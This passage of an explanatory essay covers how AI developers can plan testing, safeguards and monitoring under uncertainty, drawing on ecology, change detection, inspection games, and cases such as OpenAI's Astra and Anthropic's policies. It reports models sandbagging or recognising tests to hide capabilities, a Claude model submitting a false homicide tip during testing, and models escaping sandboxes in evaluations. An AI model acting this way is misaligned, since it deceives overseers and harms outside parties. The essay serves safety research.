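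*When to monitor or control* (Waring, Somers and colleagues, 2024) explains the pattern by separating uncertainty about the facts from uncertainty about the decision. If an invasive population is clearly large, managers should treat it even if their estimate of its size could be far off. Monitoring is worth paying for when the likely population sizes include some above and some below the size at which the best action changes.

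### What this suggests for AI safeguards

None of these studies is about AI, so applying their findings to a suspected AI capability is an inference. The inference seems reasonable when a safeguard is cheap, works fairly well and can start at once, and the available tests are weak or slow.

Suppose a model is already in use when new evidence raises the developer's estimated probability that it can carry out the network attack to 0.05. If the loss of 100 would build up evenly over a year, each week of ordinary use has an expected loss of 0.096. Safeguards like those described above would reduce this to 0.011, including the burden on users, while withdrawing the model would reduce it to 0.018. The developer should therefore switch the safeguards on immediately and test while they are running, because the expected loss from waiting a month for confirmation is far greater than the loss from a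 month of unnecessary safeguards. If the probability were above about 0.086, withdrawing the model would be better than using safeguards.

OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it decided to plan as though every new model could reach the "High" level of cyber capability. The broomrape study suggests going further when tests are weak, by keeping cheap safeguards in place even if the tests find no problem. The developer would then use the tests to help decide whether to add stronger protections or remove the ones it has.

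The comparison is weak because pest managers usually know from experience roughly how well poison or fumigation works. A developer may know even less about its safeguards than about its tests, especially how well the safeguards work against a capability that nobody has seen in use. If they prevented only half of the harm, withdrawing the model in the last example would result in much smaller losses than relying on them.

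### The nearest work on computers and AI

Nobody seems to have published a POMDP that covers an AI developer's tests, safeguards and release together, although one may exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists deployment decisions among the field's unsolved problems. It also points out that developers often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, so a realistic plan would need to include internal use as another action.

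Some recent work covers parts of the problem. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) proposes a Bayesian rule under which testers stop evaluating where their estimates are precise enough and move the effort to where they are still uncertain. This could save considerable money, since a single task in some tests of AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of computing. But the rule is designed to reduce uncertainty about the model, whereas in a POMDP, a test has value only through its effect on later decisions. *The Oracle's Gambit* models the release decision, but as a game.

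Work on *intrusion tolerance* is closer in form. Intrusion-tolerant computer systems are designed to keep working after attackers get in. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (Kreidl, 2025) models a system that can be operating normally, under attack or compromised. At each step, its operators can wait, defend against the attack, or reset the system, which takes it out of service for a while. Kreidl wrote the paper in 2010 and put it online in 2025 after a journal had rejected it, partly because reviewers found the model too simple.

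Even with perfect detectors, operators can sometimes lose less by waiting and resetting the system only after an attack succeeds, if attacks are frequent and a reset always works. For example, if attacks begin in 10% of the periods when the system is operating normally, waiting is better than resetting immediately as long as the loss from a period under attack is less than about 9% of the loss from a reset. The speed of the attacks doesn't affect that comparison. But if a successful attack would be catastrophic and a reset might not repair the damage, the operators should reset at the first sign of an attack. By analogy, a developer has more reason to act on early signs of danger when withdrawing the model later wouldn't undo the harm.

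Kreidl analyses only perfect detectors. With imperfect ones, the problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which the paper describes but doesn't solve. Operators would then have to act on the estimated probability that an attack was under way, and could spend resources on an extra scan to improve that estimate.

### Problems that are too large to solve

A developer can work out the five-test plan by hand, but the difficulty grows quickly with the number of states. Ten hazards, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, and a full plan would need a probability for every one. Finding an exact solution for a fixed number of steps is *PSPACE-complete*, and computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient general method. When the decisions continue indefinitely, no algorithm can solve every case.

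Computation is a practical obstacle even for small problems. Nicol and Chadès represented the sea otter population with just 13 states, but could solve the problem exactly for only six yearly decisions. One shortcut is to calculate the best action at a grid of beliefs and estimate the rest, but with 13 states, even a grid with steps of 10% has 646,646 points. Better methods calculate the best action only for beliefs that could arise from the starting point. Nicol and Chadès used one of these methods, which produced an approximate plan with 353 branching points.

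Large plans are also hard to use. The solution to the tiger problem has 13 straight lines, and people can follow the resulting policy as "protect for 12 years, survey for three". The solution to a problem about Gouldian finches, a threatened Australian bird, has 18,815 lines. Chadès and colleagues argue in their primer that wildlife managers need plans they can understand, perhaps more than they need plans that perform as well as possible. The same is probably true of a developer that has to explain a release to a regulator.

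### Numbers that nobody knows

The five-test plan is based on an assumed sensitivity of 0.70. If the true sensitivity were 0.40, the plan's expected loss would be 1.78, more than twice that of holding the model back. The best plan would then be to run 11 tests, with an expected loss of 0.54. Many of the ecological studies also treat uncertain numbers as known. Waring and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes managers know exactly how well their treatments work.

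A POMDP can include some of this uncertainty by treating the unknown number as part of the hidden state. In the finch problem, four experts disagreed about how the birds would respond to measures such as controlling feral cats. The researchers gave each expert's view a starting probability of 0.25 and updated it with the results of each year's management. The developer could likewise start by treating sensitivities of 0.70 and 0.40 as equally likely. The best plan would then be to run ten tests, with an expected cost of 0.48. If the sensitivity is 0.70, the developer will have run five more tests than it needed, but the loss from those extra tests is much smaller than the loss they avoid if the sensitivity is 0.40.

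This makes the calculation larger, and someone still has to choose the possible sensitivities and their starting probabilities. Clean results from the model under test do little to show which sensitivity is right, because a safe model would pass at any sensitivity. The developer would learn more by running the test on positive controls.

### States that nobody listed

A POMDP can plan only for the states its developer lists. If the developer lists network attacks but the real danger is that the AI model manipulates users, the calculation will not reveal the omission, however precise its result.

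*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a partial remedy by estimating an upper limit on the *missing mass*, the total probability of kinds of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. If those unseen kinds would together turn up in one use in 500, the missing mass is 0.2%. Testing stops when the upper limit falls below a threshold chosen in advance. The paper proves that this method controls the chance of stopping too early. As with the betting method for audits, the guarantee holds even though the results determine when testing stops. The paper also proves that testing should end eventually if the possible failures can be listed one by one, even in an endless list. Without that condition, new kinds could keep appearing forever.

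Even with a limit on the missing mass, the developer doesn't know how harmful the unseen failures would be. A failure rate of one use in 500 may be tolerable if the unseen failures are odd formatting, but disastrous if even a few help somebody attack a hospital. The developer could add a state called "something else" to the POMDP and use the limit as its probability, but would still have to guess the loss in that state.

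### Systems that respond to the plan

A capable AI model might change its behaviour in response to a developer's plan for testing and release. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) describes a test in which the model makes a series of decisions. It completes tasks for a fixed number of steps, and its scores add up to a measure of danger. If the total reaches a threshold, the evaluators judge the model unsafe. Otherwise they release it, and it can pursue its own aims unsupervised for a further period. A model that plans ahead therefore has a reason to keep its scores low.

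*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) considers a misaligned AI that can only sometimes tell tests from real use. On each input, it either finds a clue that settles the question or finds no clue. Whenever it knows that it is in a test, its best choice is to behave well. The absence of a clue can also be informative. For example, if 90% of test inputs contain a telltale sign and real inputs never do, a real input is ten times as likely as a test input to lack the sign. Running many obviously artificial tests could therefore help the AI recognise real use. In some versions of the problem, the AI behaves well in every test but may still misbehave after release. In others, tests can catch it, and the number of tests affects the chance of catching it.

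In either case, the sensitivity depends on the plan, so the developer can no longer put it into the Bellman equation as a fixed number. If more than 4% of dangerous models knew about the five-test plan and could hide the capability in every test, no number of clean results would bring the developer's belief below the release threshold. The problem is then a game between two planners. Kreidl makes the same point about human attackers, who may stay quiet when they expect the closest monitoring. The usual aim is an *equilibrium*, in which neither side could do better by changing its own policy alone.

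The developer can also reduce what a model would gain by hiding harmful aims during testing. If five clean tests lead to release without safeguards or monitoring, a model with harmful aims gains a lot by hiding them for five tests. It gains less if the safeguards stay on, because they limit its opportunity to do harm. This is another reason to plan the tests and safeguards together, and it holds even if the developer doesn't know how often models would try to hide their aims.

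## How often should a system be checked?

The five-test plan ends with a release, but a model can become dangerous afterwards, so the developer has to keep checking it. Frequent checks take more money and staff time, but they shorten the time a dangerous model stays in use before anyone finds the problem.

The *detection lag* is the time between a hazard's appearance and its discovery. Suppose the developer checks every T months. If a hazard is equally likely to appear at any point between two checks, the next check comes T/2 later on average. When each check finds the hazard with probability s, the developer needs 1/s checks on average, and every check after the first adds another T. The average lag is therefore

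T/2 + T(1/s − 1) = T(1/s − 1/2)

With monthly checks, that is half a month for a perfect test and 0.93 months for a test with a sensitivity of 0.70.

Now let c be the cost of a check, D the damage that an undetected hazard does each month, and λ the arrival rate. Checks cost c/T a month, and undetected hazards cost λD times the average lag. As T grows, the cost of checks falls and the cost of hazards rises. Their sum is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

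T = √(c / (λD(1/s − 1/2)))

Suppose a check costs 1, hazards arrive at a rate of 0.02 a month, and an undetected hazard causes 100 in damage each month. (In earlier sections, 100 was the total loss from a dangerous release.) A perfect test is then due every month, while a test with a sensitivity of 0.70 is due every 0.73 months, or about 22 days.

| Sensitivity | Lag with monthly checks (months) | Best interval (months) | Lag at the best interval (months) | Total cost per month |
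|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 2.73 |
| 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 9.50 | 0.23 | 2.18 | 8.72 |

The developer should run a less sensitive test more often. The formula also shows how much a better test is worth, because the lowest total cost depends on c(1/s − 1/2). A perfect test is a better choice than one with a sensitivity of 0.70 if it costs less than 1.86 times as much.

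Nobody knows the damage or the arrival rate precisely, but the formula takes the square root of both, so errors in estimating them have less effect on the answer. A developer who overestimates the damage fourfold will check twice as often as necessary and raise the total cost by only 25%. The formula works only for rare hazards, because it assumes that the system is safe most of the time. At a rate of 0.02 a month, a hazard appears about once in four years and lasts less than a month, so the error from this assumption is small.

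The sensitivity of a check can also depend on when it takes place. Managers in the Australian Alps visit each known site of orange hawkweed, an invasive weed, up to 12 times a season. A visit finds the plant 47% of the time before it flowers and 99% of the time afterwards, but managers who wait for flowers may arrive after the seeds have spread. Bonneau, Hauser and colleagues calculated in *Optimal schedule for monitoring a plant incursion* that eight well-timed visits would be 99% effective. Managers who can make at most four visits should make them around the time the plant is likely to start flowering. Those who can make more should add visits earlier in the season. A developer who expects better testing tools in a few months has a similar choice between a weak check now and a stronger one later, when the hazard may already have done harm.

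### When more frequent checks don't help

The lag formula treats each check as an independent chance to find the hazard. Suppose instead that the test has the blind spot described earlier, so it can't detect 20% of new hazards, and that those hazards are discovered only after a year, perhaps because somebody gets hurt.

With monthly checks, the average lag is 2.9 months, of which invisible hazards account for 2.4. Daily checks would cost about 30 times as much and shorten the average only to 2.4 months. The developer would do better to add a different test once a quarter. If that test always found half of the hazards invisible to the first test, the average lag would fall to 1.9 months.

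A blind spot also lengthens the best interval for the original test from 0.73 months to 0.99, because more frequent checks help only with visible hazards, which the test usually finds the first time. The developer should therefore run the original test less often than the formula gives. This saves about 0.35 a month, enough to pay for the quarterly run of a different test at the same price per run.

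*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives an example of a problem that repeating the same test would not have caught. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers. With reasoning on, the model behaved no differently after training on advice that was 75% harmful than after training on only correct advice. A difference appeared only when 90% of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew.

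This matters because companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money. Kaplan caused the changes deliberately and studied only two small models, so larger models may not hide changes in the same way.

### When the danger outgrows the tests

Tests can also fall behind because models keep improving. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this by putting danger on a single scale from 0 to 10. Systems move up one point per time step, and a threshold at 5 marks the level that a government or developer wants to know about.

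The quality of the tests at each level y is given by a *sensitivity function*, r(y). The larger it is, the more likely the tests are to detect a danger of about that level. The chance that the tests have missed a crossing of the threshold entirely is

e^(−total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's current level)

where the total is the area under r(y) over that range. Bova and colleagues compare strong tests with tests a quarter as sensitive. Their results fit values of about 2 and 0.5 for r(y). They then suppose that evaluators lacked the resources to build good tests for severe dangers, so that r(y) drops to 0.1 above level 6.

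For the strong tests, the total between 5 and 10 is then 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4, so the chance of missing the crossing is e^(−2.4), or about 0.09. For the weak tests, the total is 0.9 and the chance is about 0.41.

| | Strong tests: chance of a miss | Strong tests: lag if detected | Weak tests: chance of a miss | Weak tests: lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sensitivity over the whole scale | Almost 0 | 0.5 | Just under 0.1 | 1.5 |
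| Sensitivity drops above level 6 | About 0.1 | Just under 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.27 |

The weak tests seem to detect the crossing sooner when they cover less of the scale, with an average lag of 1.27 instead of 1.5, because the average includes only detected crossings and poor coverage turns late detections into misses. A developer that reports detection times only for the problems it found could likewise look better by missing problems it would otherwise have found late.

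If the threshold lies above level 6, where the tests are poor, both sets of tests miss the crossing more than 80% of the time. Strong tests at lower levels don't help, because they can't show that a system has reached the threshold. Repeating the old tests doesn't help either, because in the model a test that has missed a danger keeps missing it. New information comes only from tests that evaluators have added or that the system has become capable enough to trigger.

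Bova and colleagues also recommend dividing each period's limited testing budget between dangers near the current level and more severe ones. Evaluators who test only near the current level will increasingly underestimate the danger as systems improve, while those who test only around a distant threshold won't see systems approaching it and may be unprepared when one reaches it. Evaluators who delay have to build more tests in less time and know less about how fast the danger is growing.

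They chose these numbers only for illustration, assumed no false alarms, and couldn't work out the sensitivity function of any real set of tests. The advice to divide the budget still seems sound, because it depends mainly on evaluators not knowing how quickly the danger will grow.

### Continuous monitoring

If a failure shows up in ordinary use, the developer can detect it before the next scheduled check by monitoring a stream of conversations and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. Statisticians call this *quickest change detection*. E. S. Page introduced the usual method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), in the 1950s.

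Suppose an automatic classifier flags 0.1% of conversations when a chatbot is working normally, and would flag 1% if a new failure appeared. These are the failure rates from the earlier example of Wald's sequential test, and CUSUM uses the same likelihood ratio, but in logarithms so that the evidence adds up:

1. Start a running total at zero.
2. Add 2.30 for each flagged conversation, which is ten times as likely after the change. Subtract 0.009 for each unflagged one.
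3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level, b.

The reset keeps the total near zero while the chatbot works normally, and after the change the total climbs by about 0.014 per conversation. Without the reset, months of normal behaviour would push the total far below zero, and after a new failure it would have to climb all the way back before the alarm went off.

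Lowering the threshold b detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) shows this with a simulated signal whose average rises very slightly at the 500th sample. With b at 2, CUSUM detects the rise 60 samples later. With b at 1, it would have detected the rise sooner, but would also have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

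When false alarms are already rare, making them much rarer adds little to the lag. The average lag is then roughly the logarithm of the time between false alarms, divided by the average climb per observation, and Xie and colleagues report that no method can do substantially better. If the developer examines 10,000 conversations a day and accepts a false alarm every 100 days, the lag is about 980 conversations, or 2.4 hours. Accepting only one false alarm a century would lengthen it to 3.4 hours.

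The size of the change matters far more. If the new failure raised the share of flagged conversations only from 0.1% to 0.2%, the lag would be about 36,000 conversations, or 3.6 days, even with CUSUM tuned to that smaller change.

Albert Shiryaev's rule uses a probability instead of a running total. It assumes that a change is equally likely to happen in each period. The probability that a change has already happened is updated in the same way as the belief about a changing system, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a set level. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example with a level of 0.8, at which no more than 20% of alarms would be false. The developer should set the level much lower for a hazard that does serious damage while it goes undetected.

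If its assumptions hold, Shiryaev's rule has the shortest average lag of any rule with the same chance of a false alarm. But it needs an arrival rate, which few developers could estimate well. CUSUM doesn't need one, and Veeravalli and Banerjee note that it gives the best possible worst-case guarantee. Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, suggest a compromise for machines such as aircraft that must decide whether a runway is clear. Their monitor gives each unknown probability a range and uses the values that make the risk look highest. If the ranges are right, this avoids understating the risk, though it presumably raises more false alarms.

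### How well this works on language models

The textbook results assume that the developer knows what the data look like before and after the change, which is rarely true with language models. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the change may be in users' prompts, the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or its refusal policy.

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) examines how quickly a detector can react when a model starts making things up partway through an answer. In theory, a detector that raised one false alarm per 100 tokens could react within about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors, which learned from examples what to add to a running total of evidence, took 11 to 13 tokens, compared with 31 for a simple baseline. Made-up passages last about 11 tokens on average, so even the best detectors often react too late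 to stop one.

Those lags also count only the cases the detectors caught, fewer than a third of the total. When Itkin included the misses, the average lag was 56 to 66 tokens. Most of the shortfall came from how little information the detectors got from each token, so a better rule for combining it would not have fixed the problem.

Alarm rules tuned on one model may also work poorly on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned its rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them to two other models without retuning. In conversations with a planned change partway through, CUSUM detected 6 of 18 changes with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler rule detected 11 and 16, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a change. A developer who replaces the model in a product should therefore measure the monitor's error rates again.

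CUSUM may be better suited to AI agents, which take many actions in a row, because stopping an agent early prevents its later actions. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tests a method that adds up how surprising an agent's behaviour is at each step. The tests cover only four kinds of failure, all chosen because a program could verify them.

### Calendar, updates or continuous monitoring

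Developers can check a system on fixed dates, after every update or all the time.

| | On fixed dates | After every update | Continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at finding | Gradual changes and new methods that outsiders have developed | Hazards that the update introduced | Failures that recur in ordinary use |
| Likely to miss | Brief failures between checks | Changes that nobody announces | Capabilities that nobody has used yet |
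| Typical lag | Weeks or months | None, if the test runs before the update goes live and finds the hazard | Minutes to days |

Suppose hazards arrive only with updates, updates come every three months, and the developer can afford one test per update, with a sensitivity of 0.70. If it tests each update just before users get it, the average lag is 1.3 months, and 70% of new hazards never reach users. If it tests each system just before the next update replaces it, the average lag is 4.3 months, although the developer still pays for four tests a year. Fackler and Haight found a similar effect of timing in pest control.

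*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model systems safely, recommends testing every update on both a fixed set of requests and a fresh one. It measures how often the new version makes a different kind of decision from the old one, such as declining a request instead of answering it. A difference may be an improvement, so the measure only identifies requests that someone should review. It also misses changes in the content of an answer, which need a separate test.

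Comparing each version only with the last one can miss a slow decline. Suppose a test can only detect changes of three percentage points or more, and the model gets worse by two points a month. No monthly comparison would detect the decline, but after a year the model would be 24 points worse. The developer should also compare each version with the one it originally approved. Kaplan recommends that anyone reporting "no change" always state how large a change the test could have missed, which would make it easier to notice that a slow decline could go undetected.

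Checking after every update works only for people who know about the updates. Kaplan notes that providers change models without renaming them, and cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second test. A business that builds on somebody else's model therefore needs to run its own regular checks.

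Continuous monitoring has the shortest lag, but it covers only what people do with the system. In the running example, a model that could attack a network would look normal until someone asked it to. Monitoring is therefore suited to catching failures, but finding dangerous capabilities still requires tests that try to bring them out.

### A false tip to the police

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder. The model used the page's form to submit a tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description". The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

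An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*). The police had not known about the tip until then (Anderson, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). The website had marked it as spam, so no investigator saw it, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

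If a developer checked every 78 days and its checks had a sensitivity of 0.70, its average lag would be 72 days. But one incident can't show how often Anthropic was checking, and the incidents with the longest lags may not have been found yet.

The scope of the checks seems to have mattered more than their timing. Anthropic began reviewing records of its models' test runs on 23 July, only five days after the tip. It found separate security incidents dating back to April, the oldest at least 12 weeks before the review began. According to the Japanese trade publication ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, the review first focused on cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic later widened it to tests that used live websites. So repeating the original review every day would probably not have found the tip.

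A check for broken instructions might also have missed the false tip. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms.

Anthropic has also built a continuous check, described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. A classifier monitors for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have flagged the tip, because this task was supposed to use the web. As a broader response, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which prevents such incidents instead of detecting them sooner. Because a model can submit a form in seconds, only prevention would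 have kept the tip from being sent.

More frequent checks can't shorten the nine days between discovery and notification. In the earlier example, if a hazard kept doing damage for nine days after each discovery, the delay would add about 0.6 a month to the total cost of 2.73, however often the developer checked. A developer that responds slowly may gain more from deciding faster than from testing more often.

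### Checking people who might cheat

The hazards so far have been accidents, but a developer may also break a rule on purpose, and then the schedule of checks affects what it does. Suppose a regulator requires developers to monitor all internal use of their most powerful models, and inspects on the first day of each quarter. A developer that finds monitoring expensive can switch it off the day after each inspection and back on before the next one, so no inspection will catch the violation, however thorough it is.

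Game theorists developed the theory of *inspection games* for problems like this, including the verification of arms treaties. The inspector's remedy is to choose the dates at random. Suppose that a developer who breaks the rule for a week gains 1 if it gets away with it and loses 4 if the inspector catches it. If the inspector checks in a random fraction p of weeks, using a test with sensitivity s, the developer's expected gain is

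(1 − ps) × 1 − ps × 4 = 1 − 5ps

The developer no longer gains from breaking the rule when ps, the weekly chance of a check (p) multiplied by the check's sensitivity (s), is above 0.20. With a sensitivity of 0.70, the inspector has to check in about 29% of weeks, or 15 times a year. If the sensitivity is below 0.20, even checking every week won't deter the developer, because the checks will miss too many violations.

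| Sensitivity | Share of weeks to check if getting caught costs 4 | If it costs 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 20% | 5% |
| 0.70 | 29% | 7% |
| 0.40 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.20 | 100% | 25% |
| 0.10 | No number is enough | 50% |

A larger penalty can thus make up for a weak test or few checks. But a company can't pay more than it has, and the gain from cheating may be large when developers are racing to release a product. If the gain were 10 and the penalty still 4, checking every week with a sensitivity of 0.70 would not be enough.

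The inspector needs fewer checks when cheating takes time. If the developer had to break the rule for four weeks in a row to gain anything, checking in 8% of weeks, or about four times a year, would deter it. False alarms mean more checks are needed, because they punish developers who follow the rule and so make following it less attractive. A false alarm rate of 5% would raise the share of weeks that need a check from 29% to 30%, and a rate of 30% would raise it to 43%.

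Deterrence also depends on the inspector continuing to check as promised. Once developers obey the rule, checks find nothing and start to look like a waste of money. But if the inspector cuts them back, developers have a reason to cheat again. A regulator can avoid this by committing in advance to a budget and a published frequency, while keeping the dates secret.

Checks at random times take longer on average to find an accident than regular checks do. If checks come once a month on average but at completely random times, the average lag for a test with a sensitivity of 0.70 is 1.43 months, compared with 0.93 for regular monthly checks. Checking on one random day in each calendar month keeps the lag to 0.99 months, but a developer that has just been checked knows it won't be checked again before the next month. An inspector could make regular checks to find accidents and a few completely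 random ones to deter cheating.

None of this works if the developer knows what the test can't detect. The developer can then break the rule in a way the test will miss, so the test's sensitivity to that violation is close to zero, even if its average sensitivity is high. A model that recognises tests creates the same problem. Choosing test dates at random doesn't stop the model from recognising a test once it has begun, so the checks also have to look like ordinary use.

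## What have developers done when tests could not settle the question?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer argue, as it had for its earlier models, that the model was too weak to need stronger safeguards against misuse. It worried that Opus 4 might significantly help someone with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic hadn't shown that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out, so it released the model with the stronger safeguards.

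Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a case that a model was unlikely to reach a danger threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had passed the threshold. Besides presenting test results that showed no danger, the company had to identify the likely routes to harm, show that its testers had tried as hard as a realistic attacker would, and forecast how much the model's results might improve before the next round of testing.

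The safeguards included classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons content, and tighter security around the model's weights. On 14 May, about a week before the release, Anthropic made its security standard slightly easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against employees with access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, not from theft of the weights. The argument is reasonable, but a standard offers less assurance when the developer can change it just before having to meet it.

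Later evidence suggests the precaution may have been early rather than mistaken. In the randomised trial described earlier, novices with mid-2025 language models did no better at three virus-related laboratory tasks than novices with only the internet, so Opus 4 may have been less helpful than Anthropic feared. But in 2026, when the safeguards had been in use for more than a year, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon.

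### Astra in August 2026

OpenAI faced the same kind of question about hacking. Its Preparedness Framework gives its highest rating, Critical, to a model that can do either of the following without human guidance: find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It based that conclusion on a few days of strong test results and on expert assessments.

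| Date | What OpenAI had concluded | What it did or disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out Critical capability | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Astra might be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | No new conclusion announced | Restarted the largest run |
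| 1 September | Astra was Critical | Planned a release with stronger safeguards and limited access to the most advanced hacking abilities |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the working attacks that changed the assessment of Astra from "cannot rule out" to "Critical". Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, but it might have seen some of the answers in training. So OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

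If OpenAI had waited for this proof, Astra would have spent another 25 days under weaker controls. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that acting early brought "great cost and delays" to research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. When the monitoring system raised its most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

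It is unclear how much of this happened because of the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level until it had worked out further safeguards. But OpenAI says the two-week pause came after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, an incident that did not involve Astra. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, though the incident had shown how urgent they were. Both the framework and the incident probably mattered, so the episode is weak evidence that a written rule alone would make a developer stop.

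OpenAI no longer doubted that Astra had the capability, so the decision to release it depended on the safeguards. In tests with prompts designed to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI therefore added classifiers and account restrictions, and accepted that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

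### The UK test

In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier exercise, The Last Ones, succeeding in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

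Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted route for an attacker. The models started with a computer connected to the network but no login details, and AISI told them only to obtain an administrator's password data from the research division. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports the median time and cost of a run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
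|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, which implies with 95% confidence that its success rate on this network is at least 78%.

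Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI defenders were there to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off some Windows security features for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking in from outside. The network was small and had no cloud services, unlike most companies' systems. But the models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better software, a bigger budget or human guidance could have improved their results.

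The result fits OpenAI's Critical rating fairly well. The network was hardened, and the models devised new techniques from a single objective, much as OpenAI's definition requires. The main reservation is the setup error. The definition requires an attack from start to finish, and these attacks began partly inside the network. The next version of the test will include one starting point outside the network and one inside.

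Another outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular, reports that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any challenge in the most difficult category. Those failures don't conflict with OpenAI's rating, since a model can be dangerous without being able to break into everything.

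### The zone of ambiguity

Astra's case took less than four weeks to resolve because testers could watch the model attack a computer and check that the attack worked. Testers can't run the same kind of check for biological weapons, because they would have to let a model help build a real one. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in which its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because a model can answer questions about biology without being able to help someone make a weapon.

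Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were also ambiguous. Trials like this take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This is the problem described earlier for systems that change between tests. In an invented example, a trial lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to 2%, but the developer has meanwhile produced three new generations, each with a 10% chance of introducing the danger. The probability for the newest model is then 29%. A trial of an old model would have to be very reassuring, and the later improvements very small, to provide good evidence that a new one is safe.

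The trial can still supply data for the method described earlier, which uses past trials to forecast a new model's danger from its scores on quick tests.

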